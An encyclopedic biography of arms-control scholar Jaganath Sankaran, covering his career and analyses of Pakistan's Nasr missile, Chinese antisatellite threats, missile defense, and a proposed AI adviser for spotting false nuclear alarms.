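# Jaganath Sankaran: Career and Work on Nuclear Weapons, Missiles and Missile Defense

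## Education, research posts and teaching

Jaganath "Jay" Sankaran is an associate professor at the Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs (the LBJ School) of the University of Texas at Austin. He studies nuclear weapons, missiles and other military technology, and how new weapons change relations between rival states. His publications deal with missile defense, Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons (short-range and meant for use against troops), attacks on satellites, artificial intelligence in nuclear warning, and the use of rockets and missiles to frighten an opponent. In much of this work, he takes a weapon that one government advertises or another fears and uses engineering calculations to work out what it could physically do. He began his career as a weapons engineer in India and later moved into policy.

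### From missile engineering to policy

According to his February 2025 curriculum vitae (Sankaran, 2025), Sankaran finished a Bachelor of Technology in mechanical engineering in April 2003 at the National Institute of Technology in Jalandhar, in the Indian state of Punjab. In June he joined the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the Indian government's weapons research agency, as a scientist in Hyderabad, and he left in April 2006. By those dates he worked there for a little under three years, although biographies of him from several institutions, including the Brookings Institution, say four.

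The National Academy of Sciences gives the fullest description of the job in *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021). Sankaran modeled missiles and their paths through space and helped develop the architecture of a defense against ballistic missiles, which are powered only at the start of flight and then coast to their targets. His interest in space weapons and arms control dates from those years.

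He then moved to the School of Public Policy at the University of Maryland, where he earned a joint master's degree in engineering and public policy in May 2008 and a Ph.D. in policy studies in August 2012. His adviser was John D. Steinbruner, a political scientist who directed Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies.

The dissertation, *Debating Space Security*, examined a dispute between the United States and the governments of Russia and China. The United States held that satellites could give its forces a decisive advantage in war, and that rivals would attack them for that reason. Russia and China denied posing any serious threat to American satellites and objected that American missile defenses, guided by advanced satellite sensors, would weaken their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sankaran argued that both positions were more extreme than the technology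 justified. He found that satellites could not dramatically increase American superiority on the battlefield. He also found that they made poorer targets than they seemed, because the military spreads each function over many satellites and can replace some of them with aircraft or ground systems. He later used a chapter on the limits of Chinese antisatellite missiles as the starting point for an article.

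In the last chapter, Sankaran tested the Russian and Chinese complaint by simulating a defense against an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The defense tries to hit the missile during its boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the engines burn, using satellite sensors called the Space Tracking and Surveillance System to guide the interceptors. Even under best-case assumptions, the sensors were not good enough for the defense to destroy the missile. A real system would do worse, which strengthens the result. But the result answers only part of the complaint, because the simulation covered one set of sensors and one phase of flight, while Russia and China were worried about American missile defense in general.

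### Fellowships and the return to Maryland

Sankaran then held three fellowships in three years. From August 2012 to July 2013 he was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in Washington. He studied the European Phased Adaptive Approach, an American plan to defend Europe against Iranian missiles. Russia objected above all to the plan's fourth phase, which would have put a new interceptor, the SM-3 IIB, in Poland. After the New START treaty of 2010, Russia refused further nuclear arms talks until the United States dealt with its concerns. The United States cancelled the fourth phase in March 2013.

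The resulting study, published by RAND (2015), concluded that the reduced system did not affect Russia's deterrent and could still reach Iranian missiles "kinematically", meaning that an interceptor could get to the right place in time. The term does not cover whether the interceptor would then pick out the warhead and hit it. Sankaran presented the analysis at the Pentagon in October 2013 and at the State Department in January 2014.

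Sankaran was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs from August 2013 to August 2014. While there, he won an Abe Fellowship. The Social Science Research Council, an American research funder, dates the award to 2014 on its page *Jaganath Sankaran*. The fellowship provided $51,796 from 2015 to 2017 for a project on military stability and nuclear nonproliferation in Northeast Asia. He spent two months at the National Institute for Defense Studies in Tokyo in late 2015 and a month at Tsinghua University in Beijing in the summer of 2016.

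His third fellowship, from September 2014 to September 2015, was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Maryland hired him back in February 2015, before the fellowship ended, and he stayed until August 2018. He held a research post with some teaching at the School of Public Policy and its security studies center. His title is "assistant research scholar" in his curriculum vitae and "assistant research professor" in most biographies.

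### The University of Texas and visiting posts

Sankaran joined the LBJ School as an assistant professor in August 2018. *Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs Faculty*, a list in the University of Texas at Austin's catalog, gives his rank as assistant professor in spring 2025 and associate professor in spring 2026. The promotion therefore took effect between those two semesters, perhaps with the new academic year in autumn 2025, but no source gives the date. The university also has two undated pages titled *Jaganath Sankaran*. The Clements Center's page gives his new rank, while the LBJ School of Public Affairs page still gives his old one.

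He is a faculty fellow at the Clements Center, a history and statecraft institute at the university. He has been a distinguished scholar of the Robert Strauss Center for International Security and Law since November 2018, and has belonged to the South Asia Institute since 2020 and the Asia Policy Program since 2021. Outside Texas, he has been a nonresident fellow in the foreign policy program of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since June 2022.

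From August 2023 to July 2024, Sankaran was the Colin S. Gray Visiting Professor at the School of Advanced Air and Space Studies in Alabama, where the US Air Force trains officers in strategy. In July 2024 he became a visiting fellow in the national security division of the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates and analysis for Congress, and he still held the fellowship in February 2025.

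During his time at Texas, the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave him $124,000 between 2020 and 2022 to study antisatellite threats to the satellites used for US nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment that detects an attack and carries decisions about nuclear weapons. The Stanton Foundation gave $93,768 for a project on cooperative missile defenses. Two university awards in the summer of 2022, totaling $19,000, supported a project on machine learning in the search for nuclear missiles.

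### Teaching

The LBJ School gives his teaching areas as intelligence and national security, international affairs and diplomacy, and research and empirical methods. The courses Sankaran lists up to spring 2025 focus more on methods than one would expect from his publications.

| Course | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical Methods for Global Policy Studies | LBJ School | Fall 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024; spring 2023 |
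| Policymaking in a Global Age (science and technology policy) | LBJ School | Spring 2019 and 2020 |
| Asian Security Policy | LBJ School | Spring 2019 |
| Emerging Technologies and International Security | LBJ School | Spring 2020, fall 2022 |
| Advanced Research Methods (doctoral) | LBJ School | Fall 2019 (some weeks), fall 2021 |
| Research Writing Colloquium (doctoral) | LBJ School | Spring 2023 and 2025 |
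| Project course in international security and economic policy | Maryland | Spring 2016 and 2017 |
| Quantitative Aspects of Public Policy | Maryland | Fall 2016 and 2017 |
| International Security Policy | Maryland | Fall 2017 |
| Coercion and Deterrence in Theory and Practice | Air University | December 2023 |
| Technology and Military Innovation | Air University | April–May 2023 |

The last date is probably a slip for 2024, since the visiting professorship began only in August 2023.

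Many of his advanced students have been serving officers. At the Air Force school he was the main adviser for three theses, two by US Air Force majors and one by a Canadian, and second reader for three more. At Texas he sat on the committees of three doctoral students from the US Air Force and Army who finished in 2023 and 2024. In summer 2023 he also taught at a nuclear force analysis "boot camp" that Dartmouth College and Sandia National Laboratories ran in New Mexico.

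### Two study groups and Steve Fetter

According to university biographies, Sankaran took part in two expert studies of missile defense, one by the National Academy of Sciences and one by the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists. He had a different role in each.

The Academy's study was a joint project with the Russian Academy of Sciences. It began in early 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, and the participants acknowledged that cooperation between the two countries on missile defense was politically impossible at the time. They went ahead so that a technical analysis would be ready if conditions changed. The committees had five American and five Russian members. Sankaran was a consultant to them, but the National Academy of Sciences thanks him in the preface for having "performed much of the technical analysis".

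The committees studied how far Russia and the United States could help each other track missiles from third countries by sharing satellite and radar data, and they examined a hypothetical constellation of nine tracking satellites. They considered only missiles of less than intercontinental range so that the proposals would not affect either side's nuclear deterrent. The report was ready in 2017 but was not published until 2021, and the committees warned that its account of North Korea's missiles might be out of date by then. They did not estimate the cost of any of the proposals.

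Sankaran was a full member of an American Physical Society group of 13 physicists and engineers who studied whether American defenses could stop North Korean ICBMs. Their report, *Ballistic Missile Defense: Threats and Challenges*, appeared in early 2022. Its main finding was that the defenses had low capability and would probably stay that way for 15 years, according to *American Physical Society Releases New Report* (2022), a notice from ACDIS, the arms control program at the University of Illinois. In September 2022 the Society conceded that, because of errors, the report had understated the effectiveness of a novel plan for shooting down missiles, The New York Times reported in *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). A new edition, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), followed in February 2025. It lists ten members of the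 study group, and Sankaran is not one of them.

Steve Fetter took part in all three efforts. He is a physicist by training and a professor at Maryland's School of Public Policy, where he works on nuclear arms control and missile defense. He was also dean of the university's graduate school when the 2022 report came out. *Fetter, Sankaran Contribute to New Panel Report on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), a notice from CISSM, Maryland's security studies center, quotes his view that missile defenses "can be both ineffective and counterproductive" because countermeasures can defeat them and adversaries respond by building up their forces.

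No published biography explains how the two men came to work together. Fetter taught at the school where Sankaran wrote his dissertation and later held his research post, though Fetter did not supervise the dissertation. They also overlapped on the joint study with the Russians, since Fetter sat on the American committee from February to June 2015. The first joint publications in Sankaran's list are a short piece on the Iran nuclear deal and *A Path to Reducing Iran's Missile Threat and Reconfiguring U.S. Missile Defenses*, both from 2018, his last year at Maryland. Their longer studies of defense against North Korea came after Sankaran left for Texas.

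### Missile flight, deterrence and strategic stability

The National Academy of Sciences defines an ICBM as a missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. Its flight lasts about half an hour and has three phases. In the boost phase, which takes roughly three to five minutes, the engines lift the missile out of the atmosphere and bring it up to speed. Satellites can easily see the bright flame, and the missile is still in one piece, but an interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach it before the engines stop.

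In midcourse, which takes up most of the flight, the warhead separates and coasts through space. The defender now has perhaps twenty minutes and can fire from much farther away, but the warhead is hard to identify. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead, so the attacker can surround the warhead with cheap decoys. The terminal phase begins when the warhead falls back into the atmosphere. Air drag strips away the light decoys, but only a minute or so remains, and an interceptor can protect only the area around it. The main American defense against ICBMs, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), works in midcourse and is meant to stop a few missiles, not hundreds.

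Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. Between nuclear powers, it depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

A made-up example shows why missile defense can disturb that condition. Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival has a defense that can stop ten. If the country fires everything, 90 warheads arrive, and the defense hardly matters. But suppose the rival strikes first and destroys 90 of the missiles on the ground. The country can then retaliate with only ten, and the defense can stop them all. The defense therefore gives the rival a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the country a reason to fire early or build more missiles.

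The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defenses since 1972, and said it needed protection from North Korea and Iran. Russian officials saw this as a first step towards a system that could one day weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, and many Russians assumed that was the real aim. The two sides disagreed partly about intentions and partly about a question that calculation can settle, which is whether particular interceptors in particular places could catch Russian missiles.

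## First studies: Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons and China's antisatellite weapons

Sankaran published two articles on individual weapons in the winter of 2014–15. *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy* (Sankaran, 2015), in International Security, is about Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile. He developed *Limits of the Chinese Antisatellite Threat to the United States* (Sankaran, 2014), in Strategic Studies Quarterly, from his dissertation chapter on Chinese antisatellite missiles. In both articles he concluded that the weapon would achieve much less than its supporters hoped or the targeted countries feared.

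### Nasr and Cold Start

Pakistan first tested Nasr, a slim ballistic missile, in April 2011. Each truck-mounted launcher carries up to four missiles. Nasr's range was about 60 kilometers at first, and Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, gives 70 kilometers. The Pakistani army advertises Nasr's ability to "shoot and scoot", meaning the crew can fire and drive off before India hits back.

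Pakistani officials present Nasr as an answer to Cold Start, a plan that Indian officers and strategists conceived in 2004. India had mobilized against Pakistan in the crisis of 2001–02, but its army moved so slowly that it lost any chance of surprise. Under the new plan, as Ahmed (2016) describes it in *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability*, up to eight armored brigades would cross the border quickly and go no deeper than 50 kilometers. India would hold the captured land and offer to return it if Pakistan handed over terrorists. The plan depends on Pakistan not using nuclear weapons over a shallow loss of territory, and Pakistan built Nasr to make India doubt that it would hold back.

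### Nuclear weapons against tanks

In a companion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Destroying Pakistan to deter India?* (Sankaran, 2014), he asked how many weapons it would take to stop a major armored attack, how big each would have to be, and how many Pakistanis would die, given that the battle would take place inside Pakistan. He concluded that using the weapons would defeat their purpose. According to the abstract of *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy*, nuclear strikes in or near the crowded border regions could cause tens of thousands of civilian casualties and would risk massive Indian retaliation, which India's doctrine calls for even if the attack hits only its troops on foreign soil.

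The trouble is that tanks withstand nuclear explosions much better than towns do. Nayyar and Mian (2015), in *Pakistan and the Nasr Missile*, worked through a similar problem. The two physicists assumed tanks 100 meters apart and a bomb bursting 400 meters above them. Heat would not kill the crews. A 5-kiloton weapon, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy 32 tanks by blast and disable the crews of 190 by radiation. (The online table prints this yield as 50, an evident slip.)

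At that spacing each tank occupies a hundredth of a square kilometer, so 32 tanks fill a circle with a radius of about 320 meters. In *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*, an article for Arms Control Today, Sankaran calculated that a 5-kiloton explosion produces a pressure of 20 pounds per square inch, enough to wreck strong concrete buildings, out to about 480 meters. Weaker blast still brings down ordinary houses farther away, so it can kill people in a nearby village at a distance where a tank can survive.

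The number of weapons needed depends heavily on the spacing of the tanks, because tripling the distance between them leaves one-ninth as many inside the circle. Suppose India attacks with 300 tanks and Pakistan wants to stop half of them. The following numbers are scaled from Nayyar and Mian's figures and assume perfect aim and no overlap between explosions.

| Effect counted | Distance between tanks | Tanks stopped per 5-kiloton weapon | Weapons needed to stop 150 |
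|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 100 m | 32 | 5 |
| Blast | 300 m | about 3.6 | 43 |
| Radiation | 100 m | 190 | 1 |
| Radiation | 300 m | about 21 | 8 |

So the same weapon looks formidable or nearly useless depending on how far apart the Indian commander spreads the tanks and whether a tank counts as stopped once radiation has made its crew sick. Radiation sickness can take time to set in, and a dying crew may keep fighting for a while.

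Pakistan may also have few of these weapons. *Are Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Weapons a Mirage?* (The Diplomat, 2019) cites an estimate by researchers in Bangalore that the missile is 361 millimeters in diameter. A plutonium warhead that narrow would probably need twice the usual amount of material, and Pakistan's stock in 2013 would have been enough for only 12. On the blast figures above, twelve 5-kiloton warheads would destroy about 380 closely packed tanks, or 43 at the wider spacing. The article also raises the possibility that Pakistan is bluffing and Nasr has no nuclear warhead.

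Sankaran also argued against building it on the grounds that Pakistan's older missiles could already do the same job. A missile fired more steeply than usual climbs higher and lands closer. The Abdali, which normally has a range of 180 kilometers, lands 60 kilometers away if launched at about 80 degrees. The Ghaznavi, with a range of 290 kilometers, lands at the same distance if launched at 84 degrees. Larger warheads could also match the blast radius of smaller ones. A 15-kiloton bomb normally produces a pressure of 20 pounds per square inch out to 690 meters, but exploding it higher up, at 523 meters, reduces that distance to 480 meters, the same as for a 5-kiloton bomb.

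This last substitution matches the two bombs at only one blast pressure. The larger bomb would still spread heat and weaker blast over a wider area, so it would kill more civilians. Civilian deaths are Sankaran's main reason for thinking the weapon unusable.

### Objections, and the case for Nasr as a deterrent

In *International Security* in spring 2016, the political scientists Christopher Clary and Gaurav Kampani challenged the article, and Sankaran replied in the same exchange, *Battling over Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Weapons* (Clary, Kampani and Sankaran, 2016). The criticism was that Sankaran misunderstood how Pakistan would probably use nuclear weapons, overstated the civilian deaths from their first use, and understated the harm to the Indian army. An Indian government that believed no rational Pakistani leader would fire the weapon might treat the threat as a bluff, attack,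 and discover that it was wrong.

The objection about how Pakistan would use the weapon is strong. Sankaran started from the number of weapons needed to stop an armored attack, but Pakistan might fire only one or two, to shock India into halting or to bring in the United States. It might also choose an empty place. In a 2017 scenario on the website South Asian Voices, an Indian corps advances through a desert where few civilians live and threatens to cut Pakistan in two. Pakistan considers demonstration shots as well as strikes on massed tanks. The critics attribute to Sankaran an estimate of hundreds of thousands of immediate deaths, while his abstract gives casualties in the tens of thousands. Part of that gap may come from different assumptions about how many weapons Pakistan fires and where.

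The charge that he treats the threat as a bluff is less fair to the companion article. In it, he allowed that Nasr might have some value as a reminder to India that Pakistan can retaliate against Indian cities and garrisons. That is close to the official Pakistani view. According to Ahmed, Pakistan says that any nuclear use would have strategic consequences and that Nasr exists to deter a limited war that India might otherwise think it could fight safely. The weapons stay under central control, and officials say they will neither station Nasr at the front nor let field commanders decide to fire it. According to a Pakistani defense of the missile on South Asian Voices, conventional weapons could not have the same deterrent effect.

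If Nasr only has to frighten India, it does not have to destroy many tanks, and much of Sankaran's calculation becomes less relevant. But the threat still has to be believable. Nayan (2025), an Indian analyst, argues that Pakistan would invite a disastrous reply if it fired early, but would have little left to save if it waited until its army had collapsed. The promise of central control is also hard to reconcile with a missile that must be fired from within 60 or 70 kilometers of its target. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once worked on arms control in the office that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, expects that in a real war "battle effectiveness of the nuclear force will trump centralized control".

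Sankaran shared this worry and used two episodes to explain it in *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas*. In the 1965 war, Pakistan lost badly at Kasur, near Lahore, and won an important battle at Sialkot the next day. A commander at Kasur with nuclear weapons might have used them to avert a defeat that did not decide the war. In 2008, two days after the terrorist attack on Mumbai began, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its army and air force on their highest alert. A later Pakistani investigation traced the call to a convicted terrorist in a prison cell. Leaders who could be fooled by such a call might also misjudge an urgent request from the front.

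### How real was Cold Start?

Sankaran also concluded that Pakistan had exaggerated the danger. He traced most writing on Cold Start to two articles by Indian commentators from May 2004, which offered opinion and guesswork about a plan whose details were secret. The doctrine the Indian army published that October did not mention Cold Start. In 2010 the army chief, General V. K. Singh, said there was "nothing called 'Cold Start'". The air force disliked the idea because it would tie aircraft to supporting the army in a small area.

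His best evidence is the army's purchases and organization. Cold Start called for splitting three large strike corps into smaller battle groups near the border, but in 2014 the three corps were still in the middle of the country. India had about 4,000 working tanks, compared with 3,898 in 2003, and its armored infantry vehicles had fallen from 1,600 to 1,445. Sankaran conceded that intentions can't always be inferred from equipment totals, and that an army can reorganize without buying more tanks. He also acknowledged a complication in a footnote: in 2009 another army chief, Deepak Kapoor, had spoken of the "successful firming-up of the Cold Start strategy".

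Some Pakistanis agreed with him. *Storm in a teacup*, a column in Dawn, argued that India could not carry out Cold Start, that Pakistan's conventional forces could handle it anyway, and that Nasr was an overreaction.

In 2017 General Bipin Rawat, then army chief, contradicted the denials by acknowledging that Cold Start existed, according to The Diplomat. Sankaran's point about readiness held up longer, since the same article still described the doctrine as unfinished in 2019.

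In May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery, but Indian ground forces did not invade. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, says India had responded to terrorism more forcefully in each crisis since 2016, but finds that leaders on both sides used nuclear threats with more restraint than many outsiders think. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* likewise finds no signals in these crises that were truly meant to show preparations to use nuclear weapons.

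This supports Sankaran's view that India was not about to send its tanks across the border. A Pakistani planner could answer that Nasr deterred India from sending them, and the fighting alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The fighting does count against a broader claim by Khalid Kidwai, who headed Pakistan's nuclear planning office for many years. He said in 2015 that Nasr would "ensure that war will not break out" and close the "space for conventional war", but India later fought one in the air. Since then, India's army has moved towards a scaled-down version of the battle groups, so the reorganization that Sankaran found missing in 2014 may now be under way.

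### Chinese missiles and American satellites

In the antisatellite article, Sankaran examined the fear that China could cripple American forces in a war over Taiwan by destroying their satellites. He first compared the satellites' altitudes with the reach of Chinese missiles.

| Satellites | Altitude | Could China's missiles of 2014 reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic and radar reconnaissance | Under 1,000 km | Yes; China destroyed its own weather satellite at about 850 km in 2007 |
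| GPS navigation | 20,000 km | No |
| Communications, missile warning and most eavesdropping | About 36,000 km | No |

An ICBM that can carry two tons over 11,500 kilometers rises to only about 10,500 kilometers if China fires it straight up with a 500-kilogram payload. With 250 kilograms it reaches 15,000 kilometers, still below the GPS satellites. To reach higher orbits, China would need the large liquid-fueled rockets that launch satellites. These take time to fuel, can be seen while they are being fueled, and need hours to reach the highest orbits. In 2012 China launched nine rockets above low orbit, all from one site with three pads. In the previous five years it had never launched two within 15 days. China therefore could not have attacked dozens of satellites at once.

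Sankaran then simulated the loss of GPS satellites over the Taiwan area for 72 hours. He measured accuracy by geometric dilution of precision, which rises as the visible satellites bunch together and position errors grow. A value above six means poor service, and the normal value there was below three. Losing five of about 30 satellites pushed the value above six for five minutes, and losing six did so for 95 minutes.

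He presented those 95 minutes as the most China could gain. But he also noted that the gap would return at the same time every day, which makes the loss larger than the 95-minute figure implies. American forces could plan around a predictable gap, as he said, but Chinese forces could also time an attack to coincide with it.

American forces would have substitutes if they lost their satellites. Ships and aircraft carry inertial navigation, which tracks position from their own movements, and laser-guided bombs do not need GPS. Only about 22 percent of the bombs and missiles that aircraft delivered in the 2003 Iraq war used GPS. Ships near each other can communicate by radio. Ships depend on satellites mainly for the link to Washington, and cutting that link could leave an American commander in battle with no one to order restraint.

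Sankaran's case relied on aircraft for reconnaissance, such as JSTARS, a radar plane that can watch ground targets from more than 250 kilometers away. This is the weakest part of his case, because his examples come from wars against Iraq, which could do little to such planes, and he thought China would find them easier to attack than satellites. The US Air Force retired JSTARS in 2023. He also acknowledged that China could jam satellite signals without destroying anything, so the services satellites provide were more exposed than the satellites themselves.

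The limits Sankaran described on Chinese missiles were already in question when he wrote. In May 2013 China had launched a rocket that the Pentagon said was heading nearly to the 36,000-kilometer orbit. One American official called it the first test of a new interceptor, while China said it was a scientific flight. Chinese rockets now fly several times as often as in 2012, so the numbers in Sankaran's argument about launches are out of date. In 2022 a Chinese satellite also took hold of a dead one in high orbit and towed it away, and a weapon already in orbit does not have to wait for a launch pad.

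His argument about spare capacity has held up better, because the United States now also uses constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites, which are much harder to destroy one by one. China depends on satellites too. According to an analysis quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States, China, and Anti-Satellite Weapons*, China needs radar satellites to find ships far out in the Pacific, while the United States has other ways to operate. Burdette (2025), who cites Sankaran's article in a study of American satellites in a war over Taiwan, still describes it as conventional wisdom that the attacker has an overwhelming advantage.

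## Decisions under fear: AI in nuclear warning and the coercive use of missiles

In his work on Nasr and on antisatellite weapons, Sankaran mostly calculated what a weapon could physically do. Two later works are about how people threatened by weapons make decisions while afraid. In an April 2019 article, he proposed that artificial intelligence (AI) could help officers and presidents recognize a false warning of nuclear attack. In his first book, published in October 2024, he argued that rockets, missiles and drones influence wars mainly through the fear they cause.

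### An adviser that argues for restraint

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), Sankaran takes up a RAND report's suggestion that AI might one day serve as a "trusted advisor" in nuclear command and control, and asks what the AI should advise.

Sankaran wrote that people who handle a nuclear warning face two kinds of stress. One is overload, meaning too much information, too little time and general confusion. The other is dread of causing an immense loss of life, perhaps by mistake.

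The United States has worked on overload since the early 1950s. Its SAGE computer system sorted radar data on Soviet bombers at 24 command centers and directed aircraft and missiles to intercept them. Sankaran puts its cost at about three times that of the Manhattan Project. ICBMs could destroy those centers before the first bomber arrived, so the country came to rely on a more centralized system run by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Satellites detect a launch within seconds and follow the missile while its engines burn. Radars detect it separately once it rises above the horizon. NORAD compares the satellite and radar data, considers what intelligence agencies know about the political situation, and passes its assessment up the chain of command to the president. A missile takes between eight and 35 minutes to arrive, which leaves the president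 only minutes to decide. Sankaran thought AI could improve this system only slightly because it was already so automated.

Faster data does not reduce leaders' fear during an alert. Sankaran cited the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves a leader little to do except "endorse the claim of the sensors". He therefore wanted an algorithm that would counter this fear by generating arguments that no attack was happening. Engineers would train it on past false alerts and failures of warning systems, and it would check each alert from several perspectives besides the technical one. If the alert still seemed real after the check, leaders would at least have more reason to think their response was justified. Sankaran gave no design for the algorithm and no estimate of how often it would be wrong.

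### Petrov and Perroots

Sankaran drew his evidence from two incidents in 1983. In September Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning center, received a satellite report that five American missiles were on their way. He reported it as a false alarm. Petrov later said that he had a gut feeling and did not want to be responsible for a third world war, but he also gave a reason: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

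In November, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated a nuclear war, and some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. Sankaran presents both men as fearing the moral consequences of nuclear war, distrusting the data and challenging protocol.

That description fits Petrov much better. The declassified American report that Sankaran quotes called Perroots's recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and attributed it to ignorance. Perroots also saw real signs that Soviet forces had gone on higher alert, so a program trained to spot false alarms would have had nothing to correct. He needed to know why the Soviets were doing it, and it would be hard to train a program to answer that because historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

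Both incidents ended well without an algorithm. To estimate how much an algorithmic adviser could help, one would need to know how often other officers in the same position would have made the wrong choice, and these two incidents are weak evidence of that.

### What a second opinion would be worth

Petrov's remark about five missiles is good statistical reasoning. How seriously to take an alert depends on how likely such an attack was beforehand and on how good the sensors are.

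To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in every 10,000 judgments a warning system has to make involves a real attack. The sensors catch 99 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other occasions. In a million occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensors would detect 99 of them. The other 999,900 occasions would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even with sensors this accurate, only 99 of about 1,099 alerts, or 9 percent, would be real.

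Suppose a checker of the kind Sankaran proposed recognized 90 percent of false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5 percent of real attacks, and its mistakes were independent of the sensors' mistakes. It would label about 905 of the alerts false, and only five of those would be attacks. It would label about 194 real, and 94 of those would be attacks. The table also shows the results for a less accurate checker.

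| Checker | False alarms it recognizes | Real attacks it dismisses | Chance of an attack after a "false" verdict | Chance of an attack after a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the sensors | 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Shares many of the sensors' errors | 30% | 5% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Fooled by the attacker half the time | 90% | 50% | 5% | 33% |

With an independent checker, a "false" verdict lowers the chance of an attack from 9 percent to about 0.5 percent. That is a strong reason to wait and would prevent some mistaken launches, as Sankaran hoped. But a "real" verdict could encourage other mistaken launches, because a president who would have hesitated at 9 percent now has what looks like a second confirmation. In slightly more than half of these cases, nobody has attacked.

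If the checker shares the sensors' errors, a president who believes it is independent will take a "real" verdict to mean a 48 percent chance of a real attack when the right figure is 12 percent. Something close to this could have happened in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI given all the sensor information would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates the data that an attack would produce. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that the sites had detected nothing. A useful checker would need a similar separate source of information. Sankaran's call for other perspectives is consistent with this, but he didn't say what those perspectives would be.

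Training it would also be hard, because the public record contains only a handful of serious false alarms. If there were ten and the checker recognized them all, the test still could not rule out a true success rate as low as 74 percent, because a checker with that rate would get all ten right about one time in 20. The false alarms also had different causes. Besides the clouds and the tape, a faulty computer chip caused one in 1980, and a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995. The next may have a cause that is not in the training data. There has never been a real nuclear missile attack, so any estimate of how many the checker would miss has to come from simulations.

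An enemy who knew about the checker could try to make an attack resemble a past false alarm. If the checker learned Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles, the enemy could begin with five missiles aimed at the warning radars or the capital. The damage would depend on the country. The United States could still retaliate after wrongly dismissing a warning, because it keeps missile submarines hidden at sea. A country that would lose most of its missiles in a first strike has much more to fear from such a mistake and would probably trust the checker less.

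### The debate over AI in nuclear command since 2019

More recent writers worry less that a machine will launch missiles on its own than that AI will distort what leaders believe, and that concern applies to Sankaran's adviser. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's AI center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under time pressure. He also expects adversaries to use forged recordings and tailored disinformation to manipulate warning indicators. An adviser that draws on political intelligence as well as radar would be more independent of the sensors but easier to deceive in this way. Lin considers AI less risky where, among other conditions, mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, the AI's answers can be compared with known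 facts, and everything else keeps working if it fails. Sankaran's adviser could meet only the last of these four. It would still leave the launch decision to a human, so the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use would not rule it out.

No government is publicly known to have built such an adviser. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some projects continue, such as work on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

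Sankaran has published on AI since 2019, but as one technology among several. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, ask whether new technologies could let a state continuously track its rival's submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and could start an arms race. They say the same technologies might also help states hide their forces and improve their warning of an attack. The five technologies they examine are machine learning, small satellites, hypersonic weapons, cyber weapons and quantum sensing, according to the Asia Policy Program's *Dr. Sankaran writes on ‘Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability’* (2024). This work is closer to his 2022 project on using machine learning to find missiles than to the false-alarm adviser, which he does not appear to have developed further. His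 latest announced grant is for research on nuclear weapons used against satellites, according to the Strauss Center's *Dr. Sankaran Secures Prestigious Grant to Study Nuclear War’s Effects in Space* (2025).

### *Bombing to Provoke*

The 2019 article treats fear as a danger that good advice can reduce. In *Bombing to provoke* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Sankaran examines attackers who cause fear on purpose. He argues that the physical damage from rockets, missiles and drones matters less than how the targeted government responds.

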